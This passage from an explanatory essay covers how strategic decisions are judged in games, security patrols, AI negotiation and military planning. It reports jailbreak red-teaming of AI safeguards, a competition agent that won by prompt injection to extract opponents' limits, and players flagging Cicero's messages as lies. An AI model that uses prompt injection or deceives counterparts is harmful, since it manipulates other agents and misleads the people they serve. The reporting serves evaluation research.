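They also compared the method with local best response, the simpler poker test that Lisý and Bowling used. The table shows how much of three very weak strategies' exploitability each method found in a version of hold'em with few bet sizes.

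| Player's strategy | Trained opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Choose at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Neither method was consistently better. Local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, which works well against a player who always calls. Beating the random player requires looking several steps ahead, which local best response does not do. A judge who used only one of these methods would have missed about a third of one player's weakness, even though these players make obvious mistakes.

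A search can also miss a weakness entirely. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' trained opponent learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but found nothing to exploit in versions trained for at least twice as long. Even the finished program was not especially good. The researchers say it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, one of its lower settings. They suspect the trained opponent failed because it never won a game and so had no successes to learn from.

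The same thing happened during the nine-round repair of KataGo. Three of the intermediate versions seemed unusually hard to beat, but the final attacker beat them all. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those versions were no more robust than the others and that their original attackers had got stuck in training. A weakness can also go unnoticed through years of ordinary use. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their attack.

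A failed search for an exploit is still useful if the judge knows how thorough it was. Tseng and colleagues measure how much computation an attacker needs, and Timbers and colleagues suggest recording how much training it takes to find an exploit. Measuring this effort also distinguishes between players that are equally exploitable. A chess program that loses to one very obscure sequence of moves is as exploitable as one that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. But the obscure sequence might take months to find, which could matter more than the theoretical worst case if the program will face only people with little time to prepare.

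### Decisions made only once

All these methods require many games. People often have to judge a decision after seeing only one result, and they tend to give that result too much weight.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey reported five studies with undergraduates showing that outcomes affect how people rate decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the man had died, although the doctor knew the same facts and made the same choice in both versions.

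The studies also included gambles for money. Participants rated a choice more highly if the rejected option turned out badly. Those who were asked said outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes still affected theirs.

Ignoring the result was right in these studies because the participants knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, but someone judging a strategic move usually lacks some of that information. If a seller immediately accepts an offer of 8,000 euros for a used car, the judge learns something about the lowest price the seller would have taken. The result is then evidence, though it may be weak.

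The bluff with the Jack in Kuhn poker shows how weak the evidence from a single result can be. Suppose, as before, that the opponent calls with the Queen either 10% of the time, when bluffing is right, or 60%, when it is wrong. The bluff works only if the opponent holds the Queen and folds, which happens 45% of the time against the first opponent and 20% against the second, so the bluff fails more often than it works even when it is right.

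If the judge initially considers both opponents equally likely, one successful bluff raises the probability that bluffing was right from 50% to 69%, while one failed bluff lowers it from 50% to 41%. The judge would need to see around 40 bluffs to tell the two opponents apart about 95% of the time.

Those 40 bluffs would all have to be against one opponent who kept calling at the same rate. Poker programs can meet these conditions, but most people in a negotiation or a conflict cannot. The buyer can't make the same first offer to the same seller 40 times, because the seller would remember the earlier ones. AIVAT would not help much either, since nobody knows the odds that the seller's minimum was 7,000 euros rather than 7,900.

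The judge could instead collect 40 similar sales by different sellers. That would help show whether opening with such an offer works well on average, but not whether this seller would have accepted 7,500.

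## How are defences judged when attackers adapt?

Defences are hard to judge by results because serious attacks on airports and ports are rare, and an attacker who finds one target well guarded can choose another. Evaluators therefore rely on assumptions about what attackers know and want, and those assumptions can change which defence looks best.

### One guard and two terminals

Suppose an airport has two terminals and one guard, who stops any attack on the terminal where they are standing. An attack on terminal A costs 4 if the guard is elsewhere, and an attack on terminal B costs 1. If the guard is at A a fraction p of the time, the expected losses are

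attack on A: 4 × (1 − p)
attack on B: p.

An attacker who has studied the schedule chooses the terminal with the larger expected loss, so the guard does best by making the two losses equal. Being at A with probability p = 0.8 does this, and the expected loss is then 0.8 at either terminal. An attacker who picks a terminal by tossing a coin causes an average loss of 2 − 1.5p. Against that attacker, the guard should always be at A, which reduces the average loss to 0.5.

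| Guard's schedule | Average loss if the attacker has studied the schedule | Average loss if the attacker picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 1 | 0.5 |
| At A with 80% probability each day | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coin toss each day | 2 | 1.25 |
| A one day, B the next | 4 | 1.25 |

The last two schedules both put the guard at A half the time, and they do equally well against a random attacker. But an attacker who notices the alternation can wait for a day when the guard is at B and then attack A.

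The best schedule against an informed attacker puts the guard at A on 80% of days and at B on 20%, even though A is worth four times as much. A judge who sees the guard at B on a single day therefore can't conclude that the choice was a mistake. The judge also couldn't conclude much from seeing the guard at A ten days in a row, because this schedule produces such a run about 11% of the time.

The answer changes again if the attacker can see where the guard is standing that morning. The attacker then always hits the empty terminal, so randomising no longer helps. The 80% schedule leads to an average loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, while always guarding A leads to a loss of only 1.

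### Committing to a strategy first

Game theorists call this kind of problem a *Stackelberg game*. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and plays a best response. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example of a general-sum game in which committing makes a seemingly bad move worthwhile. Each cell below gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

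| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays X | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Y | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

X earns the leader one point more than Y whatever the follower does, so a judge who compared the two moves against a fixed reply would always call Y a mistake. If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays X, the follower plays C, and the leader earns 2. If the leader instead commits to tossing a coin between X and Y, the follower averages 0.5 from C and 1 from D. The follower therefore plays D, and the leader averages 3.5. Playing Y half the time is worthwhile because it changes what the follower does.

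### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Pita and colleagues built ARMOR, a program that plans patrols for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. The police began using it in August 2007 to choose which inbound roads should have checkpoints, and in November 2007 to assign dog teams to terminals.

ARMOR treats the police as the leader and allows for several types of attacker, each with its own probability and payoffs. For example, the police might assume a 20% chance of a well-financed attacker who could do great damage and an 80% chance of an amateur. Each type observes the checkpoint policy and then picks the road that suits it best, or decides not to attack. The payoffs depend on how much damage an attack would do and on the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. The game is not zero-sum, because an attacker may gain from the publicity even if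 the police catch them.

Finding the best schedule against several types of attacker is NP-hard in general, but ARMOR's algorithm solved the airport's dog-patrol problem with four types in under 80 seconds. Checking a proposed schedule within the model is much easier. In the largest version, the police have 784 options, but each type of attacker has only eight (attacking one of the seven terminals or staying away), so a judge can work out which one each type would prefer. The result applies to real attackers only if they resemble the types in the model, and a judge can't calculate whether they do.

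In laboratory tests, Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with ones that gave every option equal probability. With one checkpoint and one mix of two attacker types, ARMOR scored −1.72 and the equal-probability schedule scored −2.11. ARMOR also scored higher with three dog teams than the equal-probability schedule did with six, for example 1.37 compared with −1.47 on one Friday.

These scores use the same payoffs and attacker types that ARMOR optimises for, so with equal resources it could not have scored lower than the alternatives. The tests measure how much its weighting helps if the model is right. The researchers also varied the share of one of the two attacker types from 10% to 90% and found that the schedule hardly changed. This is reassuring because nobody knows the true mix, but the check does not cover wrong payoffs or a type of attacker that nobody thought of.

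The evidence from actual use is more limited. Before ARMOR, the police alternated checkpoints, so one that was active one day was inactive the next. That resembles the worst schedule in the first table, so ARMOR was probably an improvement if anyone was watching. The police liked the program and made several arrests at its checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car. Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody knows how many of those people the old schedule would have caught, or how many attackers stayed away.

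Another difficulty is that the police can override the program. Suppose there are three roads and two checkpoints, and ARMOR covers the two most important roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. If an officer rules out a checkpoint on the third road, the checkpoints are certain to be on the two most important roads. ARMOR warns officers when an override conflicts strongly with its schedule, but leaves the decision to them. A judge therefore has to assess what the police actually do, which may differ from the program's schedule.

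Some of ARMOR's developers later warned, in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), that the usual tests in computer science, such as timing an algorithm and proving that its answers are optimal, may be largely irrelevant to evaluating such systems.

### PROTECT in Boston

ARMOR assumes that each attacker calculates the best target without error. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that drops this assumption. The US Coast Guard began using the system in April 2011 to plan boat patrols in the port of Boston.

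PROTECT uses a *quantal response* model, in which attackers usually prefer better targets but sometimes choose worse ones. In the usual form of this model, the probability of attacking a target is proportional to

e^(λ × the attacker's expected gain from that target),

where λ measures how precisely the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. The two attackers in the terminal example are these extremes.

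Suppose the terminal attacker gains whatever the airport loses, and λ = 1. Each extra unit of expected damage then makes a target about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The best schedule puts the guard at A about 93% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.71. If the attacker instead chooses perfectly, they will always go to B, and the expected loss rises to 0.93. Compared with the 80% schedule, this one lowers the expected loss by 0.09 if the model is right and raises it by 0.13 if the attacker chooses perfectly.

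A company of risk analysts provided the Coast Guard's payoffs by assigning values to targets in the port based on factors such as economic damage, injuries and deaths. Boat crews are assumed to be more likely to catch an attacker the longer they spend at a target. In one example, catching the attacker is worth 150, missing the attacker is worth −50, and a patrol has a 50% chance of success. If the attacker chooses the patrolled target, the patrol is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50.

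Shieh and colleagues report simulations in which PROTECT's model performed better under uncertainty than one that assumed perfectly rational attackers. They also compared PROTECT's patrols with patrols planned by people. A team of mock attackers examined the patrols before and after the switch to PROTECT.

The mock attackers are a useful addition because they didn't have to think as the model predicted. But their comparison relies on people's opinions of how a terrorist would see the patrols. The Coast Guard was satisfied with its own new system and called the deployment a success, but that doesn't show that the system prevented an attack. Boston may also have been an easy case, since the project team chose it partly for its relatively simple and constrained geography, according to Defense Media Network.

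### Why years without an attack prove little

Suppose that successful attacks on a port normally happen about once every 20 years. If a new patrol schedule has no effect, there is still a 78% chance that the next five years will be quiet. If the schedule prevents half of all attacks, the chance is 88%. After five quiet years, a judge who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should be only 53% confident that the schedule works.

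Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that more data alone would not solve the problem. A successful attack refutes the claim that a system is secure, but no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure, because the attack may not have happened yet. For example, without a deadline, nobody can disprove a prediction that someone will eventually guess a certain password.

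The same is true of claims that a measure is necessary. To disprove the claim that a secure password needs at least eight characters, someone would have to show that some shorter password will never fail. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but by his own argument this doesn't show that the password is secure.

As a result, security advice tends to accumulate. A new attack can justify another precaution, but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary. For example, people are advised to use a different password for every account. Herley cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts and randomly chosen passwords of moderate strength would then have to remember as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

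A more modest claim, that a measure improves security, may seem easier to test by comparing people who use it with people who do not. Herley gives three reasons why finding no difference would not settle the matter:

- The measure may be a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks.
- Attackers may currently have a cheaper way in, and would switch to this one if the cheaper way closed.
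- The attack may be too rare. If it affects one user in a million each year, a study would probably need to follow millions of users for several years.

### Replies to Herley

As a partial solution, Herley suggests stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For random checkpoints, the claim could be that people who have watched the roads for a month will predict the next day's checkpoints less accurately than they did under the old schedule. Researchers could test this with volunteers, without waiting for an attack. If the volunteers predicted both schedules equally well, the claim would be false.

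Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, reject falsification itself as an outdated test of whether a field is scientific. They are replying mainly to a later survey, Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, which makes similar criticisms of security research. They argue that security researchers can explain how attacks and defences work using case studies, natural experiments and models, as well as controlled trials where those are possible, just as astronomers can study a supernova without being able to set one off.

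This is a good answer to the charge that security research is unscientific, and it supports tests like the one with volunteers, which examine why a measure should work. But it does not remove the asymmetry Herley describes. Even a detailed explanation of why random checkpoints confuse observers can't show that an airport would be unsafe without them.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that claims of security should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. In the terminal example, someone might claim that the 80% schedule limits the expected loss to 0.8. If an attacker then targeted the car park, the airport would have to withdraw the claim or revise it to include a third target. Counterexamples make claims of security more accurate over time, but they can't show that a precaution is unnecessary.

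The original claim about the two terminals needed no such revision as long as the attacker had only two options. A judge could prove it with two sums, just as a computer can calculate how exploitable a poker strategy is. Herley's problem arises because the judge has no complete list of a real attacker's options.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

A schedule that alternates days and one set by a daily coin toss would score the same against attackers who know nothing about the defence. Their scores differ only if the tester has studied the schedule and can adjust the attack to it, which researchers call *adaptive testing*. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences for AI systems that had seemed strong also failed under adaptive testing.

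Telling the tester about the defence is fair because a real attacker could discover it. A patrol schedule has to work for months or years, and anyone can watch a road. A defence that works only while its method stays secret can fail suddenly, and the defender may not know that attackers have learned it. Telling the tester also means the test doesn't have to include months of surveillance.

A fair test of the 80% schedule, however, would tell the tester the method but not each day's random choice. The schedule limits the loss to 0.8 even if an attacker knows the probability, but not if the attacker also knows where the guard will be that day. If the airport can't keep that choice secret, the tester should have it too, and always posting the guard at A will do better than the schedule.

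Assuming a very capable attacker can also lead to a worse choice of defence. Against someone who picks at random, the 80% schedule loses 0.8, while always guarding A would lose 0.5. Herley notes that attackers who have perfect knowledge and can change plans at no cost are hard to model, and that real attackers can rarely adapt so freely. A judge could run the test twice, giving the attacker inside knowledge only once, to see how much of the protection depends on the attacker's ignorance.

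### What a red team can certify

A *red team* is a group that a defender hires to act as the attacker. If the team gets into a building or a computer system, it has disproved any claim that nobody could. It may also learn how to prevent a repeat, although the attempts to repair KataGo, described in the previous section, show that fixing one version of an attack may leave others open. Swierzy and Pohl (2025), in *Make Security Scientific Again*, similarly distinguish papers that show how to exploit one piece of software from papers that present a new class of attacks, and count only the second kind as scientific.

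A well-designed defence can still be broken into. Under the 80% schedule, attacks succeed four times in five on terminal B and one time in five on terminal A, so a red team that got into B on its first attempt would have told the airport nothing new. To show that the schedule was flawed, the team would have to cause an average loss above 0.8 over many attempts, or show that it could predict where the guard would be.

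A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a red team makes 30 independent attempts of the same kind and all of them fail, a judge can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about one time in ten. But this estimate doesn't apply to other kinds of attack, and a real attacker who has failed 30 times is likely to try something else.

As in the KataGo tests, red teams can still report how much effort an attack took. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether experts can get AI models to comply with harmful requests that the models' safeguards should block. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that for every system tested, its red team found a technique that worked across a range of harmful requests. But an expert needed 40 times longer to find one for biological misuse in one model than in another released six months earlier.

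An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. The International AI Safety Report (2025) says that sophisticated attackers get past AI safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The same safeguard could look strong or nearly useless depending on how many attempts the tester made. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because attackers learn from failures and some safeguards are harder to beat than others.

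How well a defence holds also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), an AISI researcher reported that models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A red team that could only send messages to a model would tell its developer little about the risk of publishing the weights. The developer could reasonably rely on the result while the model stayed closed, but would need a new test before publishing them.

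The team's incentives affect how hard it searches for weaknesses. A team that earns the same fee whatever it finds has little financial reason to continue after the obvious attacks fail, and one that hopes for more work from a client may prefer not to embarrass that client. Paying for each success, as the Stratego researchers paid Niemeijer for each win, gives testers a reason to keep trying, but it may also encourage them to collect easy successes instead of spending weeks on one serious weakness.

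Real attackers have different incentives from red teams. They may accept risks that no employee would, or give up because they fear prison. In one of Pita and colleagues' laboratory tests, adding a second checkpoint made one of the two types of attacker stay away. A red team would have attacked anyway because that was its job, so its results could not have shown this benefit.

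## How can anyone tell whether a negotiator did well?

A negotiator usually faces someone who also wants a deal but has good reason to hide how much they would give up to get one. As with the used car, a judge may never learn whether a better price was available.

### Asking 100 or asking 70

A *reserve price* is the worst price someone would accept. A seller whose costs are 40 has a reserve price of 40, and a buyer's reserve price is the most they would pay. If the buyer's reserve price is higher than the seller's, any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal.

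Suppose this seller believes that the buyer will pay up to 100 with probability q, and otherwise only up to 70. The seller names a single price, which the buyer accepts or refuses. Asking 70 always produces a sale and earns 30. Asking 100 earns 60 from the first kind of buyer and nothing from the second, for an average of 60q. Asking 100 is the better choice only if q is more than one half.

If q is 0.7, asking 100 earns an average of 42, and three buyers in ten walk away. The seller is right to take that risk, even though each of those buyers would have paid 70 and each lost sale looks like an avoidable mistake. A seller who asks 70 closes every deal immediately but earns 12 less on average. If q is 0.3, asking 100 earns an average of only 18, so a seller who asks 100 and makes 60 is lucky.

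In poker, a long enough record eventually shows who plays better against a given opponent, but in this negotiation it may not. Both kinds of buyer accept 70, so a seller who always asks 70 could complete a thousand sales without producing any evidence about q.

The verdict also depends on whose interests the judge has in mind. The table assumes that q is 0.7.

| Asking price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
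|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 70 | 30 | 21 | 51 |

The higher price is better for the seller but worse for the two sides together, because it prevents some sales that would have benefited both. The seller's employer and a public official could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which price was better.

### Why the worst case is little help

In two-player poker, a judge who can't predict the opponent can evaluate a move by its worst case. An opponent gains whatever the player loses, so the most damaging opponent is pursuing their own interest. In a negotiation, the worst opponent for a seller is a buyer who refuses everything. The seller earns nothing from that buyer by asking 41, 70 or 100, so a judge using the worst case can fault selling below cost but can't rank the other prices. Such a buyer is also unlikely, because they give up their own gains by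 refusing.

The judge could instead assume that the buyer acts in their own interest, but would then need to know the buyer's reserve price. Even knowing that price may not be enough, because a general-sum game can have many equilibria, like the car sales at 6,100 and 8,900 euros described earlier. Some auctions have rules that make honest bidding best whatever the other bidders do, but ordinary haggling has no such rules.

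The same difficulty affects AI training. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that in finite two-player zero-sum games, a program that only plays against itself can learn a strategy that no opponent beats on average. In games that involve cooperation, even unlimited self-play may produce a program that does badly with people, because it can settle on habits that people do not share. For example, one of their earlier programs was superhuman in a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy but played poorly in games with several humans, who expected different behaviour from a potential ally.

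### How one deal affects the next

Suppose the seller can return a week later with a lower price, and both sides value a deal next week at 90% of the same deal today. A buyer who would pay up to 100 but is certain that the price will fall to 70 can gain 30 next week, which is worth 27 today, so they will pay no more than 73 now. If the same buyer is certain that the price will never fall, they will pay up to 100.

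With q still at 0.7, a seller known for never lowering a price averages 42 per customer by asking 100. A seller everyone expects to give way can ask 73 and then 70, and averages about 31. But each time a buyer refuses to pay 100, the firm seller gives up the 27 that a lower price would have earned. A judge who looks only at that sale will call this a mistake. To tell whether it was, the judge has to know how many later buyers will hear that the seller held firm.

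Tactics such as showing anger are hard to rate for a similar reason. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which expressing anger won concessions only from people who had poor alternatives to a deal. It also cites research by Barry and Friedman, who found that being agreeable was a liability when the parties were dividing a fixed amount but not when both could gain. A judge who reads a transcript may not know what alternatives the other side had, and so may not be able to tell whether an angry message was a good move.

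### Did Cicero win by talking?

Diplomacy, the game in which the self-play program did badly, depends heavily on trust. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Every turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders at the same time. They don't have to keep their promises, but an attack often needs another player's support.

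Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero, a program from Meta that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. It uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do, chooses its own moves in response, and has a language model write messages that fit the plan. In 2022 it played 40 games in an online league whose players did not know they were facing a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents.

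That score does not show whether Cicero negotiated well, because a player can also win through good tactics. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate negotiation from tactics. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers but only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

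The most useful kind of communication added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia, a power of average strength, added 2.8. This suggests that Cicero's success came mostly from tactics. However, these games only show how much talking helps against other copies of Cicero, which may be harder to influence than people.

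The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four humans in each and Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. For each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than the humans who played that power.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded the moves each player intended before they began talking. An attempt counted as successful if the player then made a suggested move that was not in the original plan. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and Cicero in 10.9%. The players knew that some of their opponents were machines, which may have made them more suspicious than the players in the 2022 league. Players in this study marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from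 humans, although the researchers' software detected fewer broken promises from Cicero than from humans.

This measure also misses some good negotiating. If Cicero talked an ally out of a planned betrayal without suggesting a particular move, the message would not count as persuasion, even if it saved the game. No silent version of Cicero played against the humans, so nobody knows how many games it would have won without talking. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Cicero persuaded people less often than human players did and still beat them.

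Rating individual messages is hard too. Cicero estimated how each draft message would affect the other players' moves, and discarded drafts that seemed likely to worsen its position. In a test with 127 situations, experts compared the messages it kept with those it discarded, and preferred the kept ones 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The test can't show whether the experts or the program were right when they disagreed.

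According to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), many studies of language models in Diplomacy still emphasise the final result and pay relatively little attention to the negotiation. One such study, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), made its results easier to compare by having selected models play France in 20 games each against the same line-up of opponents, so differences in their scores did not come from playing different powers.

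### Experiments that assign the payoffs

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by inventing the negotiation. They tell the seller what the goods cost and the buyer what the goods are worth. Because the researchers know both numbers, they can calculate whether a deal was possible, how much the two sides could have gained together, and how much each side did gain.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, used this method in a competition run from MIT. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote instructions for an AI negotiator. All the negotiators ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came mainly from the instructions. Each one negotiated with every other over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair, making about 120,000 negotiations in all. The tenancy and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain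 by giving way on the ones they cared less about. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, give later totals of 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants.

The organisers measured how much each agent won for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how the other side felt about the negotiation and how many turns it took. The agent that won most for itself used *prompt injection*, hiding commands in a message so that the AI system reading it obeys them. It made opposing agents reveal what they were willing to offer, then answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?" But the other agents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of the competition.

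The agent with the best combined results prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and protected its notes from prompt injection. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for its own gains, the 99th for joint gains and the 97th for ratings from the other side. If the organisers had counted only each agent's own gains, the agent that used prompt injection would have won.

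The other side's ratings are a rough substitute for reputation, since someone who resents a deal may refuse the next one. In the competition, the ratings had no effect on later deals because each negotiation was a single encounter. Language models gave these ratings, though they correlated moderately (0.54) with ratings from people who negotiated with the agents.

Vaccaro and colleagues also had a language model score every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. In the negotiations over several issues, their estimates imply that an agent whose warmth score was 50 higher earned about 130 more points per negotiation on average, but about 30 fewer among negotiations that ended in a deal. Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often. A judge who saw only the signed contracts would have concluded that warmth was a disadvantage.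 Both effects are small, since warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in points.

As in the rock-paper-scissors competitions, these results depend on who entered. One entrant's complete instructions were "Be the worst negotiator possible", and prompt injection works only against agents with weak defences.

### What a weaker agent costs its user

All the agents in the competition used the same model, but in practice one side may have a much better model than the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. They gave the seller's agent an estimated wholesale cost and the buyer's agent a budget, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

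Researchers compared the prices in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing they examined. With DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, on both sides, buyers got an average of 6% off the retail price. When GPT-3.5, a weaker model, replaced it as the seller, the discount rose to 17% and the seller received 14% less. The other two weak sellers received about 7% less. Weak buyers lost less, paying 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 had.

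The game that Zhu and colleagues call zero-sum is zero-sum only over the price, once both sides are going to make a deal. A failed negotiation can leave both worse off. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per completed sale but completed so few that its total profit was unimpressive. GPT-3.5 completed many sales at thin margins and made the least money of all. A judge who looked only at profit per sale or only at the number of sales would have chosen a poor seller.

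When the buyer's budget was below the wholesale cost, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal. Some agents made a deal anyway. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases at that budget. As a buyer, it sometimes kept bargaining until it ran out of turns. Several agents with generous budgets made the mistake of telling the seller how much they could spend, and some then paid more than the retail price.

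Zhu and colleagues tested models that are now old. Liang and Xu tested nine newer ones from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. Liang and Xu compared the results with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side also draws correct conclusions from the other's offers.

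The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. A client can catch this error by calculating the profit before signing, without predicting how anyone will respond.

It is harder to judge how well an agent divided the gains. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures don't show which company's models bargain best, because a model that plays both sides always averages half the gains across the two roles.

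Negotiations between different models are more informative. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains from a GPT-5.2 seller, and a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But a more capable model did not always get more when negotiating with other companies' models. The strongest Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when selling to them.

The equilibrium is an imperfect standard for these agents. Agreement takes an average of 1.25 rounds in equilibrium, while the models took 2.98. Liang and Xu calculate that if delay reduces the value of a deal, the extra rounds waste between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. But an agent whose counterpart opens with unreasonable offers may be right to continue for another round, which neither side would need in equilibrium. The delay therefore shows that the pair did badly, but it doesn't show which agent was at fault.

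What the agents were told about the cost of delay accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain in how the sides divided the gains. A company can therefore tell its agent to act more patiently than the company is. To judge whether that was wise, someone has to know both what delay actually costs the company and what the agent was told.

### Did the users notice?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) replaced invented goods with real ones. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell or buy. Agents then traded on the employees' behalf without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the items.

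Anthropic ran the same market four times, but only the deals from one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

Opus users each completed about two more deals than Haiku users. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

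The participants did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. They also ranked the results of the four runs without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results.

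The rankings are weaker evidence than the fairness scores. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the difference to be statistically significant, so a moderate preference for Opus could have gone undetected. The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes both models. The sums were small, and people might examine the price more carefully in a larger deal, such as buying a house.

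Some participants may have had good reasons not to prefer the better prices. One told his agent that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so an agent that sold his things cheaply might have served him well. Another participant's agent bought the same model of snowboard that he already owned. Even a very low price would not show that this was a good purchase, and a judge who knew the seller's reserve price would still need to know what the buyer already owned.

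Anthropic's interviews also kept it from mistakenly crediting aggressive tactics for higher sale prices. Items from sellers who had told their agents to bargain aggressively sold for about $6 more than other sellers' items, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic took the asking prices into account, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect.

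Someone judging an ordinary negotiation has neither the interviews nor the other three runs, and similar sales show only what a typical buyer would have paid. Asking the buyer afterwards is unreliable, because a buyer who expects to deal with the seller again has a reason to claim they could not have paid more. The owner of the folding bike would have known that it sold for $38, but not that a better agent could have got $65 from the same buyer.

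## How are military plans judged before the enemy responds?

A commander has to approve a plan before seeing how the enemy responds, and if the plan fails, there is no chance to try another against the same unprepared enemy. Military staffs therefore compare several plans on paper first. Some of that comparison needs only a map and arithmetic, but the rest depends on a guess about what the enemy will do.

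Armies call each candidate plan a *course of action*. Under US Army doctrine, the staff first screens out any that the available forces could not carry out, that would not accomplish the mission or that would take too many lives or resources. It then plays out the rest against an assumed enemy, scores them on criteria such as speed and expected casualties, and recommends one to the commander.

### What a staff can check without an enemy

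Suppose 60 trucks must bring supplies to a garrison within ten hours. They average 25 kilometres an hour in convoy and carry enough fuel for 400 kilometres. The staff considers a 200-kilometre northern road, a 150-kilometre southern road and a 300-kilometre mountain road. The trucks have enough fuel for any of them, but the mountain road would take 12 hours, so the staff can reject it without knowing anything about the enemy.

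The northern road takes eight hours and the southern road six, so both pass. These results are less certain than the rejection of the mountain road, because the enemy can't make that road shorter but could blow up a bridge on the northern road and delay the convoy until the next day. Checks of fuel and timing are therefore better at ruling plans out than at approving them.

Some legal checks don't require predicting what the enemy will do. Shelling a village to punish its inhabitants is illegal whatever the enemy does. But the law of war also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The advantage of bombing a bridge near a village depends on whether the enemy was going to use it, so a lawyer applying this rule has to rely on the staff's view of the enemy's plans.

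### Playing the plan against an assumed enemy

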